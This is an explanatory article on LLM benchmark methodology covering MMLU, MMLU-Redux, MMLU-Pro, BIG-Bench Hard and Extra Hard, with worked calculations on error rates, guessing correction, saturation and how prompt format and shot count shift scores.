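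Sampling alone gives the 6.49% estimate a standard error of about half a percentage point, mostly because a sample of 100 law questions represents all 1,534 (own calculation). The experts' judgments also varied. Three of them independently checked five of the subjects, and their agreement on whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

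A chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives "invalid question rates" from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for the school mathematics test GSM8K. Evaluators shouldn't compare these rates with the 6.49% estimate, because they aren't error rates for a whole benchmark. The chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious.

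Finding the remaining errors automatically proved difficult. Gema and colleagues asked four leading models of 2024 to find the faulty questions. When given passages from a search engine, Claude 3 Opus found up to 84% of the faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were sound.

Reported MMLU-Redux scores don't all refer to the same version of the test. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), for example, still describes the earlier version, with 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. Both versions keep MMLU's original questions and answer key and give the experts' corrections separately, so an evaluator can drop the faulty questions, use the suggested answers or ignore the labels. A score is hard to interpret unless the paper states the version and how the faulty questions were handled.

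### What the errors do to a score

A model that knew everything would still lose points on the faulty questions. It would score 93.5 if it got them all wrong, but it would probably get some right by luck or by guessing what the question meant. It would score 97.3 if it understood all the unclear questions and 95.2 if it had to guess on them (own calculations). Both of these scores assume that it fails every question with a wrong key, guesses at random where no option is correct, and picks the accepted answer half the time where several are correct. Above about 95, a higher MMLU score may reflect luck or familiarity with the key more than knowledge.

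For weaker models, the errors matter much less. If training raises a model's score on sound questions from 60% to 62% and changes nothing on the faulty ones, the measured gain is 2 × 0.935 = 1.87 points. Wrong keys reduce the gain by about another 0.01 points, because a better model less often picks the wrong option marked correct in the key. By the same reasoning, the 2.9-point gain in the opening example would be about 3.1 points with a perfect key (own calculations).

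The loss is larger in virology, where only 43% of the sampled questions are sound. A true gain of 2 points there shrinks to 0.86, and the wrong keys lower it further to about 0.64 (own calculations). A model's virology score is not a sound basis for conclusions unless the faulty questions are removed.

Correcting the answer key changes small models' scores only slightly. Four of the base models in *Think Twice* score 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU, with five demonstrations on both benchmarks.

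### Do the rankings change?

Gema and colleagues also conclude that the errors change the ranking of models. They compare ten leading models of 2024 on the five subjects with the most errors, using each model's score on the whole subject, taken from the public leaderboard HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and its score on only the sound questions in MMLU-Redux. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th to first when only the sound questions are counted.

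This comparison is misleading because 16th place is a rank among all models on the HELM leaderboard, while first place is a rank among the ten models. Among those ten, Llama 3.1 405B rises from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions are sound, so the ten models' scores of 0.86 to 0.93 correspond to 37 to 40 correct answers, a difference of three questions between the best and the worst.

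In professional law, the HELM score covers 1,534 questions and the other score covers 82, so a model's rank could easily change between the two even if the answer key were perfect.

Removing faulty questions cannot explain some of the score changes. GPT-4's score in human sexuality, for example, falls from 0.91 to 0.43. A score of 0.91 on the subject's 131 questions means that it got 12 wrong. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions, it would still have 71 of those right, a score of 0.86. A score of 0.43 on those 83 questions requires 47 wrong answers. The two scores must therefore come from different runs or different ways of marking.

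Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro show the opposite pattern in the same subject. Their scores rise from 0.37 to 0.94 and from 0.40 to 0.95 when only the sound questions are counted. The first version got about 48 answers right on the whole subject but 78 on the sound questions alone, which is also impossible within one run (own calculations). A safety filter may have blocked questions about sex in one run but not the other, though the paper does not discuss the cause.

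A proper test would score the same outputs twice, with and without the faulty questions. The errors could well reorder models that are nearly tied, but this comparison doesn't show that they do. It covers only five subjects and gives no reason to think that the errors reorder models on the average of all 57.

### Saturation and MMLU-Pro

GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU in March 2023. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading models of early and mid-2024 still scored 86 to 87. The *AI Index Report 2026* counts MMLU among the tests on which the best systems now meet or exceed the human level.

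Saturation is different from reaching the human level. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. If the top models are tied well below a plausible ceiling, they call it stagnation. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

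Both terms apply to the best models at a given time. Small models' scores still differ widely on questions taken from MMLU. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives MMLU-Redux scores from 38.1 to 91.1 for small models that answer without extended reasoning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists 58.4 for the Mistral-7B base model and 85.6 to 95.0 for a group of larger models.

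Nayak and colleagues left MMLU out of their main experiments because it can be a poor test of a change in training data, even for small models. A likely reason is that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, so a few thousand instruction examples add little. If so, a harder knowledge test would not solve the problem.

Wang, Ma and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to tell strong models apart again. They first removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. They then added new questions, mostly in science and engineering, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options. Experts checked the result in two rounds, removing bad questions and "wrong" options that were actually correct. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. Most have ten options, so random guessing scores about 11%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

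These changes made the test harder. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from 1 point to 9. Across 24 versions of the prompt, scores varied by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points, although it tended to lower scores on MMLU. MMLU-Pro is therefore more of a reasoning test than MMLU, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. According to Gema and colleagues, MMLU-Pro still contains some of MMLU's errors, which the checks missed.

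MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty lasted about two years. GPT-4o led with 72.6 in 2024. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) leaderboard with 92.4, and the top ten models are within 3 points of each other. Vals AI, a company that tests models, now considers the benchmark saturated and has stopped running it on new models.

Whether the top models are tied depends on how a tie is defined. The index that Akhtar and colleagues use compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap, but it uses the square root of the number of questions where the usual formula uses the number itself. For the Vals AI scores, this gives 0.72, just above the threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. With the usual formula and all 12,032 questions, the 2.2-point gap is about six times its standard error, so the test still separates first place from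 fifth (own calculations).

Small models have plenty of room to improve on MMLU-Pro. In the original paper, Llama-3-8B scores 35.4 and Mistral-7B 30.9. However, the eight models used to filter out easy questions include Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which are common base models in instruction-tuning research. The filter removed many questions that these models could answer, so MMLU-Pro probably makes them look weaker next to models that weren't used in the filter. The filter could also explain part of a tuned model's gain over its own base model, because the base model got some of the remaining questions wrong by chance and would get a few of them right after almost any further training. Comparing two tuned versions of the same base model largely avoids this problem, because the filter affects both in much the same way.

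## BIG-Bench Hard: what it tests, its shortcuts and its ceiling

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues created BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) by selecting 23 of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Like MMLU-Pro, BBH is hard because it was filtered to keep what models did badly on, but the filter removed whole tasks rather than single questions.

### Selecting the tasks

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters that Suzgun and colleagues used to select tasks for BIG-Bench Hard. They first removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters, and tasks that use neither multiple choice nor exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

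BBH is therefore a list of tasks that language models couldn't yet do in 2022. It is not a representative sample of reasoning problems, and no theory of reasoning determined the mix. Because the models had to answer directly, the last filter probably favoured tasks that need several steps of working, where chain of thought helps most. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, cite a 2024 result in which GPT-4 did about as well as humans or better on 17 of the 23 tasks.

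Most tasks have 250 questions, but causal judgement has 187, snarks has 178 and penguins in a table has 146. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects have 750 each, split equally between versions with three, five and seven objects. Some papers count every version as a task and get 27 tasks. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts them this way, with the same total of 6,511 questions.

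The average depends on how the tasks are counted. A 10-point gain on each of the two larger tasks adds 0.9 points to an average over 23 tasks, 2.2 points to an average over 27, and 2.3 points to an average over all questions (own calculations).

### What the tasks ask

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, divide BBH into 11 algorithmic tasks, which a short program could solve after extracting the data from the question, and 12 language tasks. Two of the language tasks depend mainly on world knowledge, so the table lists them separately. The guessing scores are estimates (own calculations) because the number of options varies within some tasks. The last column gives the chain-of-thought scores that Cohen and Cohen measured for a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They seem to have used only one version of each of the two larger tasks.

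| Group | Task | Questions | Guessing | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Boolean expressions | 250 | 50 | 92.6 |
| Algorithmic | Dyck languages (closing brackets) | 250 | 0 | 62.7 |
| Algorithmic | Geometric shapes | 250 | 10 | 53.3 |
| Algorithmic | Logical deduction | 750 | 23 | 96.3 |
| Algorithmic | Multi-step arithmetic | 250 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Algorithmic | Navigate | 250 | 50 | 97.9 |
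| Algorithmic | Object counting | 250 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Algorithmic | Temporal sequences | 250 | 25 | 100.0 |
| Algorithmic | Tracking shuffled objects | 750 | 23 | 100.0 |
| Algorithmic | Web of lies | 250 | 50 | 100.0 |
| Algorithmic | Word sorting | 250 | 0 | 91.4 |
| Language and common sense | Causal judgement | 187 | 50 | 64.9 |
| Language and common sense | Date understanding | 250 | 17 | 92.6 |
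| Language and common sense | Disambiguation (pronouns) | 250 | 33 | 80.0 |
| Language and common sense | Formal fallacies | 250 | 50 | 57.4 |
| Language and common sense | Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 250 | 50 | 85.8 |
| Language and common sense | Penguins in a table | 146 | 20 | 92.8 |
| Language and common sense | Reasoning about coloured objects | 250 | 6 | 94.7 |
| Language and common sense | Ruin names (humorous misspellings) | 250 | 25 | 86.6 |
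| Language and common sense | Salient translation errors | 250 | 17 | 70.5 |
| Language and common sense | Snarks (sarcasm) | 178 | 50 | 89.0 |
| World knowledge | Movie recommendation | 250 | 25 | 87.9 |
| World knowledge | Sports understanding | 250 | 50 | 97.4 |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) prints a sample question for 19 of the tasks. The question on tracking shuffled objects takes three trivial steps, but a mistake in any one of them makes the answer wrong. Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, so Alice has pink and Claire has yellow. Alice and Bob then swap, which gives Bob pink. Finally, Claire and Bob swap, so Bob ends up with yellow.

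Causal judgement has no such procedure. In the sample question, Frank tries to shoot his neighbour, but his hand slips and the shot goes wild. The bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbour. The model has to say whether a typical person would call the shooting intentional. The expected answer is no, which reflects a common human judgement that a model can't derive from the facts of the story alone.

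For sports understanding, the model judges whether a sentence is plausible. In the sample sentence, Bam Adebayo scores a reverse layup in the Western Conference Finals. The expected answer is yes, because the player, the shot and the event all belong to basketball.

### Guessing, and how to correct for it

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) names several weaknesses of BBH, starting with how much a model can score by guessing. Eight of the 23 tasks have two possible answers, and another five have at most five. A model that understood nothing but always gave a valid answer would score about 27, the average of the guessing scores in the table.

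To correct a task's score for guessing, subtract the guessing level and divide by the room above it:

corrected score = 100 × (score − guessing level) ÷ (100 − guessing level)

After correction for chance, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result still scores 100. A score of 75 becomes 50 on web of lies, where guessing yields 50, but stays at 75 on multi-step arithmetic. The evaluator corrects each task's score before averaging. For Claude Sonnet, this lowers the BBH average from 85.5 to about 79 (own calculation). Its formal fallacies score falls from 57.4 to 14.8, because the model did only slightly better than guessing on that task.

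The Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking of open models that stopped taking entries in March 2025, published BBH scores corrected for guessing. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) gives 19.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 34.9 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's uncorrected score must be about 44, because the leaderboard used 24 of the 27 subtasks, all as multiple choice, and guessing yields about 30 on those (own calculations). A reader who compared 19.8 with another paper's uncorrected scores would wrongly think the model did worse than guessing.

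The correction also magnifies chance variation. Pawitan and Holmes calculate that scores from pure guessing have a standard deviation of 3.7 points on causal judgement and 3.2 on formal fallacies. After the correction, these become 7.4 and 6.4. Three leading models of 2024 scored 62% to 70% on the two tasks when answering directly, or 24 to 40 after the correction.

Models that write out their reasoning can score below the guessing level, because they may never finish or may give their answer in a form that the marking program can't read. The leaderboard took the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so every model always had one. Training that only taught a model that writes out its reasoning to end with a valid answer could raise its BBH score by up to 27 points without improving its reasoning.

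### Shortcuts and short questions

Some BBH questions can be answered without solving the problem. In the geometric shapes task, the model is given the drawing commands of an SVG image and has to name the resulting shape. The command M moves the pen to a point, and L draws a straight line to the next one. Kazemi and colleagues point out that whenever there are three L commands, the answer is "triangle", so the model can ignore the coordinates. Kearns prints a sample question with eight L commands, and its answer is "octagon".

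Not every model uses the shortcut. Claude Sonnet scored only 53.3 on geometric shapes, its lowest score on any BBH task. But training on similar drawings could teach a model to count commands, which would raise its score without improving its spatial reasoning.

BBH questions are also short, averaging 700 characters across tasks, and most need only a few reasoning steps. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models at the time, which already had difficulty with a few steps. A high BBH score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a long argument or find the relevant facts in a long document.

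### Faulty questions and labels

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 200 questions from each of three BBH tasks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand those that at least one model got wrong. They found nine badly written questions (4.5%) in object counting and none in logical deduction or navigate. The true number may be higher, because the method misses faulty questions where every model's answer matches the key.

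Programs generated the questions for these tasks, which probably explains the low error rates. There seems to be no comparable check of the other 20 tasks, and these results are a poor guide to the ones that rely on human judgement, such as snarks and causal judgement.

Two of the printed samples are doubtful. Adebayo's team when BBH appeared, the Miami Heat, plays in the Eastern Conference, so a model that knows this could reasonably call the sentence about the Western Conference Finals implausible and be marked wrong. One movie recommendation question seems to split a single film, *Tetsuo: The Iron Man*, into two options. It has five options instead of the four specified in the task description, though the right answer is still clear.

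Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in the worked examples for three of the tasks. In multi-step arithmetic, the example changes −41 to −61 halfway through, then gives −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183. Suzgun and colleagues accepted the corrections, so older copies of the prompts may differ from newer ones. The effect on scores is probably small, since demonstrations with deliberately invalid logic worked almost as well as valid ones.

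### Saturation

Claude Sonnet averaged 85.5 on BBH in 2024, but it was much closer to the ceiling on some tasks than on others. It scored above 90 on 12 of the 23 tasks, including 100 on three. Perfect scores on all 12 would have raised its average by only 2 points, so the other 11 tasks accounted for 12.5 of the 14.5 points it was missing (own calculations). By early 2025 the best models averaged above 90, and Kazemi and colleagues observed that BBH was disappearing from reports on new models.

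The small models common in instruction-tuning research are far from this ceiling. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's corrected score of 34.9 corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 54 (own calculation), which leaves room for a better model to score higher.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) as a successor to BBH, replacing each task with a harder one that needs similar skills. In word sorting, for example, the model now sorts words by an alphabet with two letters swapped, and in hyperbaton it has to infer the adjective order of an invented variant of English. BBEH has 4,520 questions, with 200 per task except for 120 in disambiguation. Its inputs are about six times as long as those in BBH, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers are about seven times as long.

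The researchers made each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70%. For Boolean expressions, they first tried longer formulas, but one model wrote a line of Python to evaluate them. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". The researchers acknowledge that this procedure biases the benchmark towards the two models' weaknesses and makes it unfair to compare those models with others.

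In the first tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came top with 44.8, while no general-purpose model got above 9.8. These are harmonic means, which are much lower than ordinary averages when a model does badly on a few tasks. The BBEH version adds 1 to each task score to avoid dividing by zero:

harmonic mean = number of tasks ÷ sum of 1/(score + 1)

A model that scores 80 on one task and 5 on another has an ordinary average of 42.5. Its harmonic mean, with 1 added to each score, is only 2 ÷ (1/81 + 1/6) = 11.2, because the low score contributes over 90% of the sum in the denominator. Kazemi and colleagues chose this measure to reward models that are competent at every kind of reasoning. The table compares the harmonic mean with the share of all questions answered correctly.

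| Model | Share correct | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2 | 44.8 |

DeepSeek R1 answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 2.0 Flash but has a lower harmonic mean, mainly because it scored 0 on two tasks. If it had scored 10 on each, its harmonic mean would have risen from 6.8 to 14.9, but its ordinary average over tasks would have risen by only 0.9 points (own calculations).

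Very low scores don't always reflect poor reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues found that most scores below chance came from models that ran out of space and started producing nonsense before giving an answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports the same problem in newer tests. GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3.3 70B had nearly equal accuracy (19.1% and 20.3%) but harmonic means of 4.0 and 8.7. The evaluation program could not extract an answer from 58% of GPT-OSS 20B's outputs, compared with 4% of Llama's.

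By July 2026, the largest Gemma 4 model, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had scored 74.4 on BBEH. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives this score, along with 53.0 for the 12-billion-parameter version and 21.9 for the smallest. These scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, so they are comparable with o3-mini's 54.2, not its 44.8. The older Gemma 3 27B scores 19.3 in the same report and 18.8 in the BBEH paper, which suggests that the two evaluations are comparable. Gemma 4 31B came only 43rd in a June 2026 ranking based on human votes, so the leading models may already be close to BBEH's ceiling.

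BBEH is a poor replacement for BBH in research on small models. The two models in the table with 7 and 8 billion parameters score only 2 to 4 points above random guessing. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives each task's most common answer. Training on automatically generated reasoning problems raised the model's score by roughly 3 points, to 14.3.

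### Does the average measure one ability?

Kearns tested whether BBH measures a single reasoning ability, in which case models that do well on one task should do well on the others. In the leaderboard results of 4,395 open models on 19 of the tasks, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 for penguins in a table and reasoning about coloured objects, which both involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 for sports understanding and web of lies. Some of the correlation reflects model size, because larger models tend to do better at everything. After Kearns allowed for size, the average fell to 0.48.

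Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In a standard analysis, one general factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. A revised analysis included model size and converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the maximum of 100. It found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest in simple counting and look-up tasks, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third in tasks that require tracking a changing situation.

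Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. The results don't quite support this, because converting the scores without including size gives almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The number of abilities the analysis finds therefore depends heavily on how the scores are scaled. The leaderboard tested models without chain of thought, so the pattern could differ with it.

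Comparing models with different training gives clearer evidence that the tasks do not all measure a single ability. On BBEH, o3-mini scored 90.0 in object counting and GPT-4o scored 6.5. But GPT-4o did better at recognising sarcasm, with 38.5 to o3-mini's 24.0, and both scored 54.0 in causal understanding. Training that greatly improves formal reasoning can evidently leave judgements about people and language unchanged.

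A model can also raise its BBH average a great deal by mastering a few narrow skills. *Don't Train It, Write It* considers six subtasks with fixed templates: the three versions of tracking shuffled objects, web of lies, navigate and Boolean expressions. Perfect scores on these would add 21.4 points to the corrected average of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. This would bring it to about 41, above the 7-billion-parameter version's 35, without any improvement on the other 18 subtasks.

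An almost unchanged average can hide large changes in individual tasks. When Cohen and Cohen rewrote the worked examples in the style of a program trace, Claude Sonnet's BBH average rose by only 0.9 points, but its score rose by 14 points on multi-step arithmetic and 12 on hyperbaton, and fell by 13 on geometric shapes. Evaluators who claim that a new dataset improves reasoning should publish the score for each task and separate averages for the algorithmic and language tasks.

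## Building the few-shot prompt and choosing the number of examples

Evaluators usually add an instruction, some solved examples and, for tuned models, a chat template to the benchmark's questions. They also decide whether the model should reason in writing before it answers. Each of these choices can change a score by several points, and some can turn a gain from training into a loss.

### The three standard prompts

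| | MMLU | BBH | TyDi QA (gold passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Five from the same subject | Three from the same task | One |
| Contents of each | Question, four options, correct letter | Question, written reasoning, answer | Passage, question, answer |
| After the demonstrations | New question and options | New question | New passage and question |
| Expected reply | A letter | Reasoning, then an answer | A few words from the passage |

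An MMLU prompt starts with a line that introduces multiple-choice questions on the subject being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues print a short version with two demonstrations from high school mathematics. The first asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with the answer B, and the second asks for the sum of the powers of i up to i²⁵⁹, with the answer A. The new question is how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps = 7 yaps and 5 yaps = 3 baps. The prompt stops after "Answer:", and the model should continue with C, the letter for 40. The evaluation program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

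A BBH prompt starts with a description of the task, followed by demonstrations. In one demonstration for Boolean expressions, the question is the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". The reasoning begins with "Let's think step by step", gives the order of operations, and shows that "not not True" is True, which makes the whole expression False. It ends with "So the answer is False", which lets a program find the answer after "the answer is". Demonstrations for direct answering contain only questions and answers.

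For TyDi QA, Xia and colleagues list nine demonstrations for nine languages, so each prompt presumably contains one demonstration in the same language as the question. A Finnish demonstration could be a paragraph about a lake, a question about its depth and the answer "92 metriä" (92 metres). This would show the model that it doesn't need to answer in a full sentence.

### Where five, three and one come from

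MMLU's development set has five questions per subject, which limits the prompt to five examples. GPT-3's score rose with each example that Hendrycks and colleagues added, from 37.7 with none to 43.9 with all five. A sixth might have raised the score further, so five is not necessarily the best number.

BBH prompts have three demonstrations because Suzgun and colleagues wrote three for each of the 23 tasks, with the reasoning worked out by hand. For TyDi QA, Wang and colleagues followed Google's PaLM 2 technical report and used one example, which they explain is meant to familiarise the model with the answer format. Prompt length is probably another reason to stop at one, because each further demonstration adds a paragraph.

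The numbers of examples used for the three benchmarks are conventions, and their main advantage is that other papers use them. The number a paper reports can also differ from the number in the prompt. Five MMLU history examples with long extracts may not fit into a small model's context window, and some evaluation programs then drop examples until the prompt fits. A paper may report such a run as 5-shot even though the prompts for some questions contained three or fewer examples.

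### Adding a chat template

Instruction-tuned models usually learn from text in a chat format. In the Tülu study, one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-text marker follows each response. An evaluator using this template for a few-shot prompt can put all the demonstrations and the new question in one user message, or make each demonstration a separate exchange between user and assistant.

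The position of "Answer:" matters too. If it ends the user's message, the model starts its reply after it and may begin with "The correct answer is" instead of a letter. A program that compares the probabilities of A to D at that point is then comparing letters the model was unlikely to write next. If the evaluator puts "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn instead, the letter comes next, as in the plain prompt.

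Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA lost several points when they left the end-of-text marker out of its input, but GPT-3 scored about the same in most formats they tried.

A base model has never seen the chat template, so evaluators normally give it the plain prompt. The base and tuned models then differ in their prompts as well as their training. Wang and colleagues did this for the ToxiGen safety test, but they don't say whether they used a template for MMLU, BBH or TyDi QA, and they don't measure the template's effect. Anyone who wants to match their numbers has to check the published code.

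### How the shot count changes the verdict on MMLU

The table shows the MMLU scores of some LLaMA models from the Tülu study. The changes are relative to the base model of the same size at the same shot count (own calculations).

| Model | 0-shot | Change | 5-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base model | 42.3 | | 46.4 | |
| 13B + FLAN V2 | 50.6 | +8.3 | 51.2 | +4.8 |
| 13B + Tülu mixture | 49.3 | +7.0 | 51.9 | +5.5 |
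| 13B + ShareGPT | 49.3 | +7.0 | 47.7 | +1.3 |
| 13B + Dolly | 45.6 | +3.3 | 45.1 | −1.3 |
| 13B + Baize | 43.7 | +1.4 | 41.6 | −4.8 |
| 13B + Open Assistant | 43.3 | +1.0 | 36.7 | −9.7 |
| 65B base model | 58.7 | | 63.3 | |
| 65B + Tülu mixture | 59.2 | +0.5 | 60.8 | −2.5 |

Training on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, looks slightly useful at 0-shot and very harmful at 5-shot, although the model and the questions are the same. The 7-point gain from ShareGPT in the opening section was a 0-shot result, and with five demonstrations the gain is only 1.3 points.

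Instruction tuning also helped more at 0-shot than at 5-shot in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They trained 14 versions of the 13B model, of which 13 beat the base model at 0-shot but only seven did at 5-shot. On average, training these 14 versions raised the 0-shot score by 3.2 points and lowered the 5-shot score by 0.9 (own calculations). All three of their tuned 65B models also improved at 0-shot and got worse at 5-shot.

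The number of examples can also change the gap between two tuned models. The 13B models trained on ShareGPT and on the Tülu mixture tie at 49.3 at 0-shot, but the Tülu model leads by 4.2 points at 5-shot. The 7B versions are 0.3 points apart at 0-shot and 7.6 apart at 5-shot. A paper on data selection that reports only one shot count can therefore miss a large difference between two training sets, or make a difference look more general than it is.

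### Why demonstrations help some models more than others

In the Tülu results, the five demonstrations raised the 13B base model's score by 4.1 points but left the average score of the 14 tuned versions unchanged (own calculation). This is probably because demonstrations mainly show the form of the answer, which a tuned model may already produce without them.

Other experiments fit this explanation. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested six families of models that process images and text. Examples barely helped the instruction-tuned models, while some of the less adapted ones gained more than 10 points. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B's accuracy on a synthetic task rose from 0.80 to 0.91 with ten demonstrations that showed only the answer format. Several other models gained nothing from the same demonstrations.

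A model that already knows the format might gain nothing from demonstrations, but that wouldn't explain why some models score lower with them. The 13B Open Assistant model scored 6.6 points lower with five demonstrations than with none. The next largest drops were 2.1 points for the model trained on Baize, a dataset of conversations ChatGPT held with itself, and 1.6 for the one trained on ShareGPT. These three datasets are the only ones with multi-turn conversations. Perhaps a model that has learned to treat its input as a conversation handles a list of solved exam questions badly. The 7B results only partly fit this idea. The ShareGPT model lost 5.0 points, but some models trained on single requests lost about as much, including one trained on Unnatural Instructions, which lost 5.3.

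Prompt length may also matter. Wang and colleagues truncated the 65B model's training texts to 1,024 tokens, half the limit for models up to 13B, so some 5-shot prompts are probably longer than any text it was tuned on.

Whether the 0-shot or 5-shot result matters more depends on the claim being tested. A 0-shot test is closer to normal use, since few users supply five solved examples before they ask a question. But a tuned model can score higher on it just by having learned the format, so a 0-shot gain is weak evidence of new knowledge. A 5-shot test shows the format to both the base and tuned models, but it puts the tuned model at a disadvantage if the examples make its answers worse.

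An evaluator can also compare each model at its better setting. The base 13B model's better score is 46.4, so the model tuned on ShareGPT scores 2.9 points higher and the one tuned on Open Assistant scores 3.1 points lower (own calculations). The evaluator should choose the setting using MMLU's validation questions rather than its test set.

### Written reasoning or direct answers on BBH

Wang and colleagues also ran BBH in two ways, with direct answering and with chain of thought. Both versions used three demonstrations.

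| Model | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B base model | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA 7B + SuperNI | 37.4 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 13B base model | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| LLaMA 13B + ShareGPT | 23.1 | 40.4 |
| LLaMA 13B + human data mixture | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA 13B + Tülu mixture | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| LLaMA 65B base model | 46.2 | 58.1 |
| LLaMA 65B + human data mixture | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| ChatGPT | 49.0 | 66.1 |
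| GPT-4 | 50.9 | 88.0 |

Fine-tuning the 13B model on ShareGPT lowers its score by 14 points with direct answering and raises it by 1.1 points with chain of thought. The direct-answering score of 23.1 is below the 27 or so that a model would get by always giving a valid guess, so some of its replies must have missed the expected format. ShareGPT responses average 358 tokens, so the model probably wrote explanations where the demonstrations gave one-word answers.

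SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with mostly short answers, has the opposite effect on the 7B model. Training on it raises the direct score by 5.2 points, but with chain of thought the model scores only 3.3, nearly 30 points below the base model. Since the model still answers the same tasks well directly, it has probably stopped writing the reasoning and closing phrase that the program looks for, rather than forgotten how to do the tasks.

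The better training mixture also depends on whether the model answers directly or uses chain of thought. The human data mixture contains only data written or annotated by people, while the Tülu mixture adds responses from OpenAI models. At 13B, the human mixture scores 3.2 points higher than the Tülu mixture with direct answering and 3.7 points lower with chain of thought.

Most of the difference between the strongest models doesn't show up with direct answering. GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by 1.9 points with direct answering and by 21.9 with chain of thought. A 65B LLaMA model trained on the human mixture would rank above GPT-4 if only direct answers counted. Among the base models, chain of thought adds 2.2 points at 13B and 11.9 at 65B, so a weak model may gain little from it even when nothing is wrong with the prompt.

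### Which examples, in what order and format

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much the reasoning in BBH demonstrations matters by rewriting it with nonsensical steps that still led to the right answer. One of the rewritten steps is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. They wrote each invalid example once and did not revise it to improve the score.

On average over the 23 tasks, demonstrations with valid reasoning worked best, those with invalid reasoning did almost as well, and direct answering did worst, though any of the three could score highest on an individual task. Demonstrations apparently help largely by getting the model to write intermediate steps and end with an answer in the right form. The experiment covered only one model, OpenAI's Codex, which is unusually strong on the algorithmic tasks. The invalid demonstrations also kept the correct answers and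 some true statements, such as the order of operations in Boolean logic, so the content could still matter.

A similar experiment on school mathematics supports this reading. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of the demonstrations for GSM8K with "xxx", and scores fell as they masked more. Demonstrations that kept only the phrase "So the answer is" still helped, but with fully masked ones, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level.

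One study compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity to the question, diversity and length of reasoning. With recent models, none was reliably better than using no examples. Varying the number of examples occasionally raised scores by about 0.2 points, which is too small to matter.

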